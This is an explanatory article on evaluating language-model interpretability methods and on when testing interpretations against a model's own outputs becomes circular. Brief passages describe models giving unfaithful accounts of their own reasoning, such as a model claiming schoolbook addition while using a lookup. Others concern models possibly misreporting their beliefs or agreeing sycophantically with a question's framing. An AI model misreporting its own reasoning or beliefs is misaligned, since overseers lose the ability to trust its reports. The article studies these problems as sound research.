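# Scoring interpretations of a language model against the model's own outputs: when it tests faithfulness and when it is circular

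## What does it mean to check an interpretation against the model's own outputs?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its output. For language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, an explanation might be a score for each word of a question, a quantity read from the model's internal state, or a paragraph of reasons. An *interpretation* is any such claim about how or why a model produces its output, and the *target model* is the model the claim is about. Interpretations can be wrong, so researchers compare them with a *reference*, which is very often something else the target model has put out, such as its answer or the probability of that answer.

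Comparing an interpretation with the model's own outputs can be a real experiment if the interpretation could have failed. But when the interpretation and the outputs used as a reference share a source, they would agree almost regardless of what happened inside the model, and the comparison is close to circular. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about what a language model computes and what kinds of interpretation people check this way.

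### From text to an answer

Software first splits the input text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The paper *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, drawing partly on the vectors at earlier positions but never on those at later ones. These intermediate vectors, one for each layer and position, are the model's *activations*.

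After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the activation at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. A single run of the model produces only these probabilities for the next token. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

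Suppose the target model is given a one-sentence film review, "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb," and asked whether the review is positive or negative. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 and replies "positive". The model's activations produced this reply, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all of them. For a large model, that means hundreds of thousands of numbers per token, without labels for what they represent.

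### Scores, probes and written reasons

An *attribution score* is a number for how much one part of the input contributed to the output. For the review, a method might give "superb" a score of +0.6, "thin" a score of −0.2 and "the" something near zero. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe the general form as a list with one entry per part of the input; researchers also score components inside the model in this way. Some methods compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, instead erased a word from sentences in film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored near the top. A few words got negative scores because the model did better without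 them, including "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some label from a model's activations. To build one for film reviews, a researcher runs the target model on a few thousand reviews, saves the activation at some chosen layer and position, attaches "positive" or "negative" to each saved vector, and fits a classifier to the pairs. The usual choice is a linear one,

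$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers learned in fitting, and $g$ turns the result into a probability for each label. The target model itself does not change. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the technique, concludes that such experiments can indicate what information the activations encode, or give up easily. Whether the model uses the information is a further matter. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out, activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on.

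*Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. For example, when asked to work out step by step the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, takes the square root of 25 + 144 to get 13, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. This example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that argues against taking such text as an explanation without further checks. The model writes the reasoning token by token, and each token becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. However, it may leave out other things that influence the answer. For the film review, the chain of thought might be: "The complaint about the plot is mild and the praise for the acting is strong, so the review is positive."

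Chain of thought is unusual among these interpretations because the target model generates it, whereas researchers compute attribution scores and probe readings with methods they choose. The text is therefore both an output and an interpretation, so researchers can check it against other outputs or use it to check other interpretations.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

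An interpretation can be plausible without being faithful. The position paper by Barez and colleagues describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 + 59. They found internal components that work like a lookup table, for adding "something near 36" to something near 60, alongside components that calculate. When they asked the model how it had got the result, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup. A reader would have no reason to doubt that description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that many plausible stories fit any given behaviour after the fact.

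An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the content-word highlights more because they look better, and would make better decisions as a result.

They therefore exclude human judgement of the interpretation from any test of faithfulness. People who already understood how the model reached its output would not need an interpretation, and without that understanding, nobody can supply correct interpretations to grade against. They also exclude human-provided correct answers to the task, since an interpretation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

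*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that includes 2,000 film reviews, notes that earlier evaluations often compared a model's rationales with human judgments. If human readers mark "superb" as the decisive word and an attribution method picks it too, the method agrees with the readers, but the target model may have relied on the word "but". The scores of Li and colleagues track the likelihood of the correct label, even when the model chooses a different one. When the model calls a good film bad, the word that caused the error therefore gets a negative score.

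The ideal reference would be the model's true internal process, but this is usually unavailable unless researchers planted the mechanism themselves. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this ground truth inaccessible because the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand, and add that outsiders can access many models only through an interface that returns text.

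Jacovi and Goldberg found that many output-based tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this assumption but don't defend it. If an interpretation describes the process correctly, following it should lead to the model's own decisions, so a mismatch counts against the interpretation. It is much less safe to infer the same process from the same predictions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, observe that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts.

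Some recent work gets around the problem by writing outputs into the definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires of a faithful attribution that its scores predict, within a set tolerance, the observed effects of a given family of *interventions*, meaning deliberate changes to the input, the reasoning text or the activations. It adds that training must have prepared the model for the altered states in question. The survey by Barez and colleagues supplies a way to measure the agreement. Let $M(f(x))$ be some number taken from the output for input $x$, such as the probability of "positive". The effect of replacing a part $S$ is

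$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \text{ replaced}})),$$

and the measure is the correlation, over many inputs, between this effect and the attribution score $a(S,x)$. In the survey $S$ is a component inside the model, but the same arithmetic works for a word. A researcher who accepts this definition needs no separate argument that effects on the output reveal faithfulness. The price is a narrower meaning of the word, since a score can predict the effect of removing a part without any account of how the model uses that part.

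### Which outputs serve as references

Five kinds of output turn up in this role, and the film review can supply all of them.

- The answer, here "positive". Every model gives one, but it is coarse: a word can matter a good deal without tipping the answer.
- The probability of the answer, here 0.90. It registers smaller shifts, though a researcher needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not offer.
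- The change in the answer, or in its probability, after an intervention. Deleting "superb" intervenes on the input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate an intervention on activations: save an activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", put it in the matching place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and see whether "Rome" gives way to "Paris".
- The stated reasoning, that is, the chain of thought or a reason the model writes on request. A researcher might ask whether some reading of the activations matches it.
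- The model's statement of its belief, for instance its reply to "Do you believe that the writer liked the film?" Researchers who look for beliefs in the activations can use such replies as labels. The reply can differ from the answer to the original question, even within one conversation.

### One review, three checks

To check the attribution score of +0.6 for "superb", we delete the word and run the model again on "The plot is thin, but the acting is." If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, we compare the score of 0.6 with the drop of 0.5. Over many words and reviews, we can instead compare the ranking of the scores with the ranking of the drops. A match can be hard to interpret because some of the drop may be due to the shortened sentence being ungrammatical. Madsen and colleagues replace missing words with "[REDACTED]" to avoid ungrammatical text. The meaning of a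 match also depends on how the 0.6 was computed, because some methods, like that of Li and colleagues, get their scores by erasing words.

Suppose the probe takes the activation at the end of the review and returns "positive", and the model also answers "positive". The researcher counts this as a match and calculates the percentage of matches over a thousand reviews. That percentage depends on the labels used to fit the probe, which might be human readers' ratings or the model's own answers to the training reviews.

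In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding version. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the adjectives to find a single direction that separated positive from negative. The labels came from the word lists, not from the model's answers. To test the direction, they took the value along it from one text, put it into the run on a text of opposite sentiment, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, the swap at the best layer reversed the predicted sentiment in 86.4% of the template cases but only 16.8% of cases from a collection of real film reviews. Swaps along a random direction reversed it in 0% and 0.6%. The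 probe's direction clearly affected the output, but on real reviews the effect was usually too weak to change the prediction.

A written reason is the simplest interpretation to check and the hardest to assess. Someone reads "the complaint is mild and the praise is strong", concludes that a model reasoning this way would answer "positive", and finds that it did. This compares the verdict the reason supports with the verdict the model gave, but the reason and the verdict come from the same reply, and the reason was already in the model's input when it produced the answer. A researcher can make the check stricter by changing the reason to "the complaint is severe and the praise is faint" and letting the model finish. If the answer is still "positive", the original reason was irrelevant to it by the standard Barez and colleagues use in their position paper.

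Madsen and colleagues test written explanations differently, also on film reviews. They ask the model to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment, redact those words, and give the model the redacted review in a fresh session, so that the earlier exchange cannot affect the reply. The model may now also answer "unknown". An explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review, and the researchers count a pass as faithfulness. But they directly observe *self-consistency*, agreement among a model's outputs, which can hold whether or not any of those outputs describes the internal process.

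## When are the model's outputs a fair reference?

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that evaluations typically measure how well an explanation fits the model's own predictions, because the model's true process is usually unavailable. To judge whether that comparison is fair, a researcher needs to know what the output is evidence of and where the interpretation's information came from.

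### The thing to be explained, or testimony

An interpretation might claim that the word "superb" in the film review caused the model to answer "positive". This claim is about what produces the model's answers, so a researcher can fairly test it by replacing "superb" with another word and seeing how the model answers the altered review.

A researcher might test the claim that the model believes the writer liked the film by asking the model. If it answers yes, that answer is a report about an internal state, and the report may be wrong. Training may have taught the model to agree with whatever a question suggests, in which case it would answer yes even without the belief.

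*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes its standard for a good test from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this component and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". There would have been no reason to expect that answer if the original component had nothing to do with Texas, and the test didn't rely on anything the model said about itself.

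Some claims need both kinds of evidence. Anthropic researchers built a system that turns activations into English descriptions and descriptions back into activations. In one experiment, the description said that even numbers are rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and altered the target model's activations to match. The model's outputs changed, which they took as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state influences the choice, but point out that editing a representation of the task instructions, or a mere disposition towards some output, would have had the same effect. The changed outputs are good evidence that the state affects the answer, but much weaker evidence that it is a belief.

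### Four ways to share a source

Even when the output is the thing to be explained, agreement is cheap if the interpretation and the reference come from the same place. There are four common ways for this to happen:

- **The test repeats the method's own computation.** A method scores "superb" by deleting it and recording the fall in the probability of "positive", and a researcher then checks the score by deleting "superb" and recording the fall.
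- **The explanation contains the answer it is scored on predicting.** An observer reads "the praise is strong, so the review is positive" and correctly predicts that the model answered "positive".
- **The labels come from the statements whose honesty is in question.** A researcher wants a probe that can tell whether the model says what it believes, and fits it to labels taken from what the model says it believes.
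- **The interpreter shares the target model's knowledge and can guess.** A second language model sees the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" along with the target's activations, and reports that the target has Paris in mind.

Guessing has become a bigger concern as researchers use language models as interpreters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an automated system that explains what a model's components do. The system appeared competitive with human experts on six tasks from the literature, but such systems may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), the target and the interpreter were the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the interpreter had all the target's knowledge.

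Researchers can find most of these problems by checking whether the interpretation could have failed, whether its score exceeds a no-access baseline, and whether the score falls when the activations come from a different or randomised model.

### Could the interpretation have failed?

Lee and colleagues require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove them wrong. Šekrst and Geld add that the test must be able to refute the interpretation, and that the interpreter's training should not have been able to adapt to it. A simple way to apply this is to write down, before running the test, a result that would count against the interpretation. No such result exists when a researcher checks a deletion score by repeating the same deletion.

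The choice of test inputs also matters. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the Spanish masculine article "el". In their toy data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The claims "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" therefore pass or fail together, although only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Adding more sentences of the same kind would raise confidence in both claims equally. To tell them apart, the test must include men who are not doctors or doctors who are not men.

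### Does the score exceed a no-access baseline?

A *no-access baseline* is the score reached by a predictor that sees the text but none of the model's internals. *Uplift* is what the interpretation adds to it:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{score with the interpretation} - \text{score of the no-access baseline}.$$

Suppose a tool reads a model's activations and predicts its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. It gets 87 right. Coin flips would get about 50, but the model answers YES to 80 of the questions, so always predicting YES gets 80. Someone who sees only the questions, and has some sense of how such models answer, gets 85. The tool's uplift is therefore 87 − 85 = 2 points. If a report gives only the 87, its readers can't tell that the questions alone were enough to get 85.

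The two points may also be luck. The tool might be right on 8 questions that the reader got wrong and wrong on 6 that the reader got right, with the two doing equally well on the other 86. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6 about 79% of the time, so a tool that adds nothing would often produce a difference this large. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the uplift would be clearly real, though still small.

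In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison at scale. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from a target model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would change a behaviour seen in the transcript. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had one of three tools that read the target's activations. Without the transcript-only baseline, any of these tools could have seemed to work. Another predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them.

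Karvonen and colleagues also ruled out some easier ways to get a high score. The tools could read activations but not change them, because a predictor that can intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment it is supposed to predict. A language model wrote the descriptions of the edits without information about their effects, so the wording could not reveal the result. In a related test, about whether removing a hint would change the model's answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B answered Yes almost every time. It scored about 50% because the researchers had balanced the true and false cases. Answering Yes every time would have scored 80% on a set like the 100 questions above.

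Karvonen and colleagues also tried the baseline idea on discoveries. Anthropic's paper on written descriptions of activations reports several causes of odd behaviour found with its tool. In one case, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Karvonen and colleagues described four such behaviours, without the causes, to two models whose training data predated the paper. Each model gave its five best guesses in each of ten attempts. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data first in nine. The original researchers had confirmed the discoveries by other methods, but since models could often guess the causes from the descriptions alone, finding the right cause is weak evidence that the tool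 extracted it from the activations.

The baseline should come from a strong reader, because otherwise the uplift partly measures the reader's weakness. That reader should also have any easy options a real user would have, including asking the target model. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "elicitation confounder" for cases where interpretability gets credit for information that prompting could have revealed. It therefore controls how many queries each predictor may make.

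High uplift can mislead when the explanation contains the answer. A reader who is told "so the review is positive" will easily outperform a reader who sees only the review, so the uplift will be large but uninformative. Researchers can fix this by removing the answer from the explanation or by giving it to the baseline reader too. Alternatively, they can score predictions about new inputs, whose answers the explanation does not state.

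### Does the score fall with a different or randomised model?

An interpretation that describes what a model has learned should get worse when the learning is gone. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts how Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea in 2018 to saliency maps, attribution scores for the pixels of an image. They compared maps for properly trained networks with maps for networks with random weights or trained on random labels. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. Most of the others produced very similar maps in every case, including sensible-looking maps of a handwritten 0 for a network that classified digits no better than chance.

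*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found activity related to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. A simple probe on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted their sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. The network had learned nothing, but its activations depended on the words in the input, and that was enough for a probe to learn from. A probe's score on a trained model should therefore be compared with the score on the randomised one, which may be well above 50%. The paper collects similar results for attribution, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into many candidate features) and causal methods, all of which can return plausible explanations of random networks.

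A researcher can also randomise single blocks of layers, or use a checkpoint from partway through training, to help locate what the interpretation depends on. Swapping in activations from a different trained model tests whether the interpretation is specific to the target model. If a description fits equally well with activations from another model given the same text, it may be describing the text, or it may be describing something both models do, since models trained on similar data can solve a problem in similar ways. An unchanged score is therefore harder to interpret here than with random weights. A fall in the score is only modest support for the interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations of a trained model can all beat a random network.

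### Older accounts of the same fault

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticised "double dipping", the use of the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. In one example, they used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that differed between conditions using all of the data, and only then split the data into halves for training and testing a classifier. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy.

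Then they put random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. When they selected the voxels properly, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore given equally good scores to a real finding and an artefact. The researchers judged that 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one circular analysis.

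Their main remedy, independent data, helps less in interpretability. It works in brain imaging because the problem there is noise, which differs in new data. If a method deletes words to compute its scores and the test deletes the same words, a new batch of film reviews will show the same perfect agreement. Similarly, an interpreter that can answer the new questions as well as the target can may still guess the target's answers.

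*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) gives a broader account that covers such cases. On this account, an analysis is circular when a researcher adopts a hypothesis because it passed a test that was almost bound to favour it. This can happen because of noise, or because the test uses a weak rival model that leaves out existing knowledge. Rubinov illustrates the weak rival with an invented property called "cosmicity", the resemblance of a system to the universe. The brain has billions of nested and interacting parts, so it would easily score higher on cosmicity than a rival model that ignored the known structure of neural circuits. Yet that known structure may well account for all of the resemblance. In the example of the 100 questions, coin flips and constant YES answers are weak rivals of this sort, and the reader of the questions represents existing knowledge.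 Rubinov estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

Psychologists who validate tests call the reference a "criterion", and use the term *criterion contamination* when something extraneous influences it. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a supervisor who rates an employee's decision making after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The rating then agrees with the test partly because the supervisor knew the score. The term dates back at least to 1950, when Brogden and Taylor published a classification of such biases.

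A language model that answers with its own chain of thought in its input is in a similar position to the supervisor. But while the supervisor's knowledge is a nuisance to the psychologist, the reasoning's influence on the answer may be what the interpretability researcher wants to study. The researcher can measure that influence by intervening on the reasoning, but not by simply checking whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

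Kwak (2025), in *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment*, describes a subtler form of circularity. The standard diagnostic criteria for dementia require objective cognitive decline, so doctors use cognitive tests to make the diagnosis. Researchers who then validate a cognitive test against that diagnosis risk exaggerating the test's value through circular reasoning. Withholding the test's results from the doctors only partly solves the problem, because the diagnosis may still rest on other tests that share elements with it. Kwak recommends predicting later outcomes, such as who will develop dementia. The closest equivalent in interpretability is to predict the result of an intervention that nobody has yet performed.

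### Partial circularity, and what a failure shows

Circularity comes in degrees because a method and its reference can share only some of their information. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish analyses whose results do not depend on the data at all from the more common kind, in which the results reflect the data but assumptions distort them to varying degrees. The same holds for attribution. If a researcher scores "superb" by deleting it and tests the score with the same deletion, the test must agree with the score. If the test deletes "superb" and "acting" together and compares the fall in the model's output with the sum of their separate scores, the two will probably agree but may not, because the effects of two words need not add up.

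What a pass is worth depends on how often a wrong interpretation would have passed too. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the only options, which is a simplification since faithfulness itself comes in degrees, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

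Suppose right interpretations pass a certain test 99% of the time and wrong ones pass it 90% of the time. If an interpretation had a 50% chance of being right before the test, passing raises that to about 52%. Failing lowers it to about 9%, because wrong interpretations fail ten times as often as right ones. Failing a nearly circular test can therefore be strong evidence against an interpretation, even though passing is almost no evidence for it. For example, if a chain of thought ends with "so the review is positive" and the model then answers "negative", the text is a poor account of that answer, though a match would have been very weak evidence that the text was faithful. If every interpretation passes the test, a pass is no evidence at all, and a failure probably means there is a bug in the code.

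The refutation depends on correct interpretations rarely failing, which may not hold when the outputs are the model's testimony about itself. Suppose a probe indicates that the model believes a statement is false, and the model says it is true. The probe may be wrong, or the model may be misreporting its belief, which is what the probe was meant to detect. The three checks can't settle which, because a probe fitted to the model's own statements could have been at risk of failing, beat a reader of the text, and collapse on a randomised network, yet might still track only what the model is going to say.

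## Do tests of attribution scores merely repeat the attribution method?

Deleting "superb" from the film review tests only one attribution score. In practice, researchers usually test a whole ranking of words at once:

1. Run the target model on the text and note its answer and the probability of that answer. For "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", this is "positive" at 0.90.
2. Rank the nine words by attribution score.
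3. Remove the top few, say "superb" and "acting".
4. Run the model on the remaining words and note the new probability of the original answer, even if the model now gives a different one.

If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the drop is 0.60, and a ranking that produces a larger drop counts as more faithful. The test requires no human labels and no knowledge of the model's internals. But many attribution methods work in much the same way, so the test can be partly or wholly circular.

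### The formulas

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, write the average fall over $N$ texts as

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\,\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's original answer to text $x_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is the text without its top $k$% of words. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". On a graph of the probability against the number of words removed, the average fall across all values of $k$ is the area between the curve and its starting level. Some researchers report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, in which case lower is better.

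The ERASER benchmark introduced two related measures for a rationale $R$, a set of words that supposedly explains the answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid R \text{ alone}).$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it makes the answer much less probable, and low sufficiency, because the answer stays about as probable when the model sees only the rationale. For "superb" and "acting", comprehensiveness is 0.60. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 when it sees only those two words, sufficiency is 0.02.

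These measures depend only on which words come first. *Infidelity* also depends on the sizes of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019):

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\right)^2\right].$$

$\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, $f$ is the model's output, and $I$ is a random perturbation drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. For words, $I$ can be a list with a 1 for each word to remove and a 0 for each word to keep. Then $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the removed words' scores, which is the predicted fall in the output, and the square bracket is the observed fall. If "superb" has a score of 0.6 and "acting" has a score of 0.1, the predicted fall from removing both is 0.7. If the output actually falls by 0.6, the squared error is 0.01. Lower infidelity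 is better.

Finding the scores with the lowest infidelity is a regression problem. Each perturbation supplies one data point: the entries of $I$ are the predictors, the observed fall $\Delta = f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the outcome, and the scores are the coefficients. At the minimum, the derivative of the expected squared error is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[I(I^{\top}\phi - \Delta)] = 0$. If the matrix below has an inverse, this gives

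$$\phi^{*} = \left(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\Delta],$$

the least-squares solution that Sarpong and Commey (2026) also present in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey. The model enters this formula only through its responses to the test's own perturbations. The attribution with the best possible score is therefore a summary of the test results, and different perturbations will produce a different "best" attribution.

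The 2019 preprint of the infidelity paper proves that three well-known attribution methods each give the best scores under some version of the infidelity metric, depending on which perturbations it uses. If each perturbation sets one feature to zero, the scores with zero infidelity are those of *leave-one-out* attribution, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output. If each perturbation is a vanishingly small change to one feature, they are the gradient, the output's sensitivity to such changes. If the perturbations change certain random groups of features, the best scores are Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others.

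### Leave-one-out under another name

Ju and colleagues argue that the standard test, AOPC, is itself an attribution method. It scores a group of words by removing them and recording how far the model's predicted probability falls. When the group is a single word and removal means deletion, AOPC becomes leave-one-out attribution. A researcher who uses AOPC to judge another attribution method therefore measures how similar the two methods are, which does not necessarily show how faithful either is.

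To see whether this matters in practice, Ju and colleagues trained BERT to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset and compared three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that BERT considers likely in that position and averages over them. HEDGE splits the sentence into spans and scores each span by replacing all the other words with blank padding and measuring how far the prediction lies from the decision boundary. The researchers then varied how the test removed words. The table shows the best result in each row in bold.

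| What the test does | Measure | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | AOPC (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Deletes important words | AUC (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.324 | **0.391** |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.702 | **0.617** |
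| Pads out unimportant words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | **0.978** | 0.928 |
| Pads out unimportant words | AUC (higher is better) | 0.896 | **0.984** | 0.874 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the way it does. HEDGE came last in the first four tests and first in the two that Ju and colleagues designed to suit it. Anyone can apparently promote a particular method by choosing a test that suits it.

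The experiment is partly circular. Leave-one-out was likely, but not certain, to score best under deletion, because it removes only one word at a time, whereas the first two tests, as described in the papers Ju and colleagues took them from, modify 20% of a sentence's words. Some of the gaps are also small, such as 0.391 against 0.378. The padding tests differ from the others because they blank out the unimportant words and leave the important ones in place. This makes them closer to tests of sufficiency, which may be part of the reason HEDGE scored best on them.

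Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that full circularity also occurs. One published metric is the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the falls in the model's output when words are deleted one at a time. Leave-one-out scores are those same falls, so their correlation is 1.0 for any model. Zhou and Shah then ask why, if a metric measures faithfulness, researchers don't search for the explanation that maximises it. They built such a search for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over rationales of every length. The search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step.

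On a RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences, the search scored 0.720 and random attributions scored 0.006. LIME, which fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on altered copies of the text, scored 0.649. Leave-one-out scored only 0.469, even though no method can beat it when the test deletes one word at a time. Simple gradients scored 0.218.

The gradient result is the most informative of these. Computing a gradient does not involve deleting anything, so gradients could easily have failed to predict the effects of deletion. They largely did fail, although they did much better than chance. The standard test is therefore a real experiment when applied to gradients. A high score for the searched ranking proves little, because the search was designed to achieve it. Zhou and Shah therefore also tested their explanations on other metrics and on models with a known correct answer.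 The explanations held up well, so optimising for a deletion metric does not necessarily produce meaningless explanations.

### Two words that do the same job

Zhou and Shah mention the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective may not change the model's output because the others remain. As a simpler case, suppose a toy model outputs 1 if a text contains "great" or "superb" and 0 otherwise, and that the text contains both.

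Leave-one-out scores a word by comparing the model's output on the full text with its output on the text without that word. Without "great", the output is still 1, so "great" scores 1 − 1 = 0. "Superb" also scores 0 for the same reason, even though the output depends only on these two words.

To calculate Shapley values, we add the words to an empty text in every possible order and average each word's contribution. "Great" contributes 1 when it comes first, because it raises the output from 0 to 1, and 0 when it comes second, because "superb" has already raised the output to 1. Its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and "superb" also gets 0.5.

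We can now test both sets of scores by deleting words and comparing the observed fall with the sum of the deleted words' scores.

| Words deleted | Observed fall | Leave-one-out prediction | Squared error | Shapley prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "superb" | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| both | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 |

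Leave-one-out is guaranteed a perfect result if the test deletes single words, because its scores are the changes in output from those same deletions. If the test deletes both words, Shapley values are guaranteed a perfect result, because they always add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with this additive property trivially pass a check of it.

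A test that mixes the deletions has a different winner again. Suppose it deletes both words with probability $q$ and otherwise deletes one of them at random. The least-squares formula then gives each word a score of

$$\frac{2q}{1 + 3q}.$$

This is 0 when $q = 0$, as in leave-one-out, and approaches the Shapley value of 0.5 as $q$ approaches 1. If all three deletions are equally likely, the best score is 1/3 for each word, with an infidelity of 0.11, compared with 0.17 for Shapley values and 0.33 for leave-one-out. The best score therefore changes with the test, even though the model stays the same.

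None of these scores reveals the model's rule. If the model needed *both* words to output 1, leave-one-out would give 1 and 1, but the Shapley values would still be 0.5 and 0.5. Deleting both words would again lower the output by 1, so Shapley values would pass that test perfectly on two models with different rules.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

The toy model has a well-defined output for every combination of words, but a real model must process inputs like "The plot is thin, but the is", which resembles almost nothing in its training data. The broken sentence itself may therefore cause some of the fall. This problem is separate from circularity and remains even if the attribution method never removes words.

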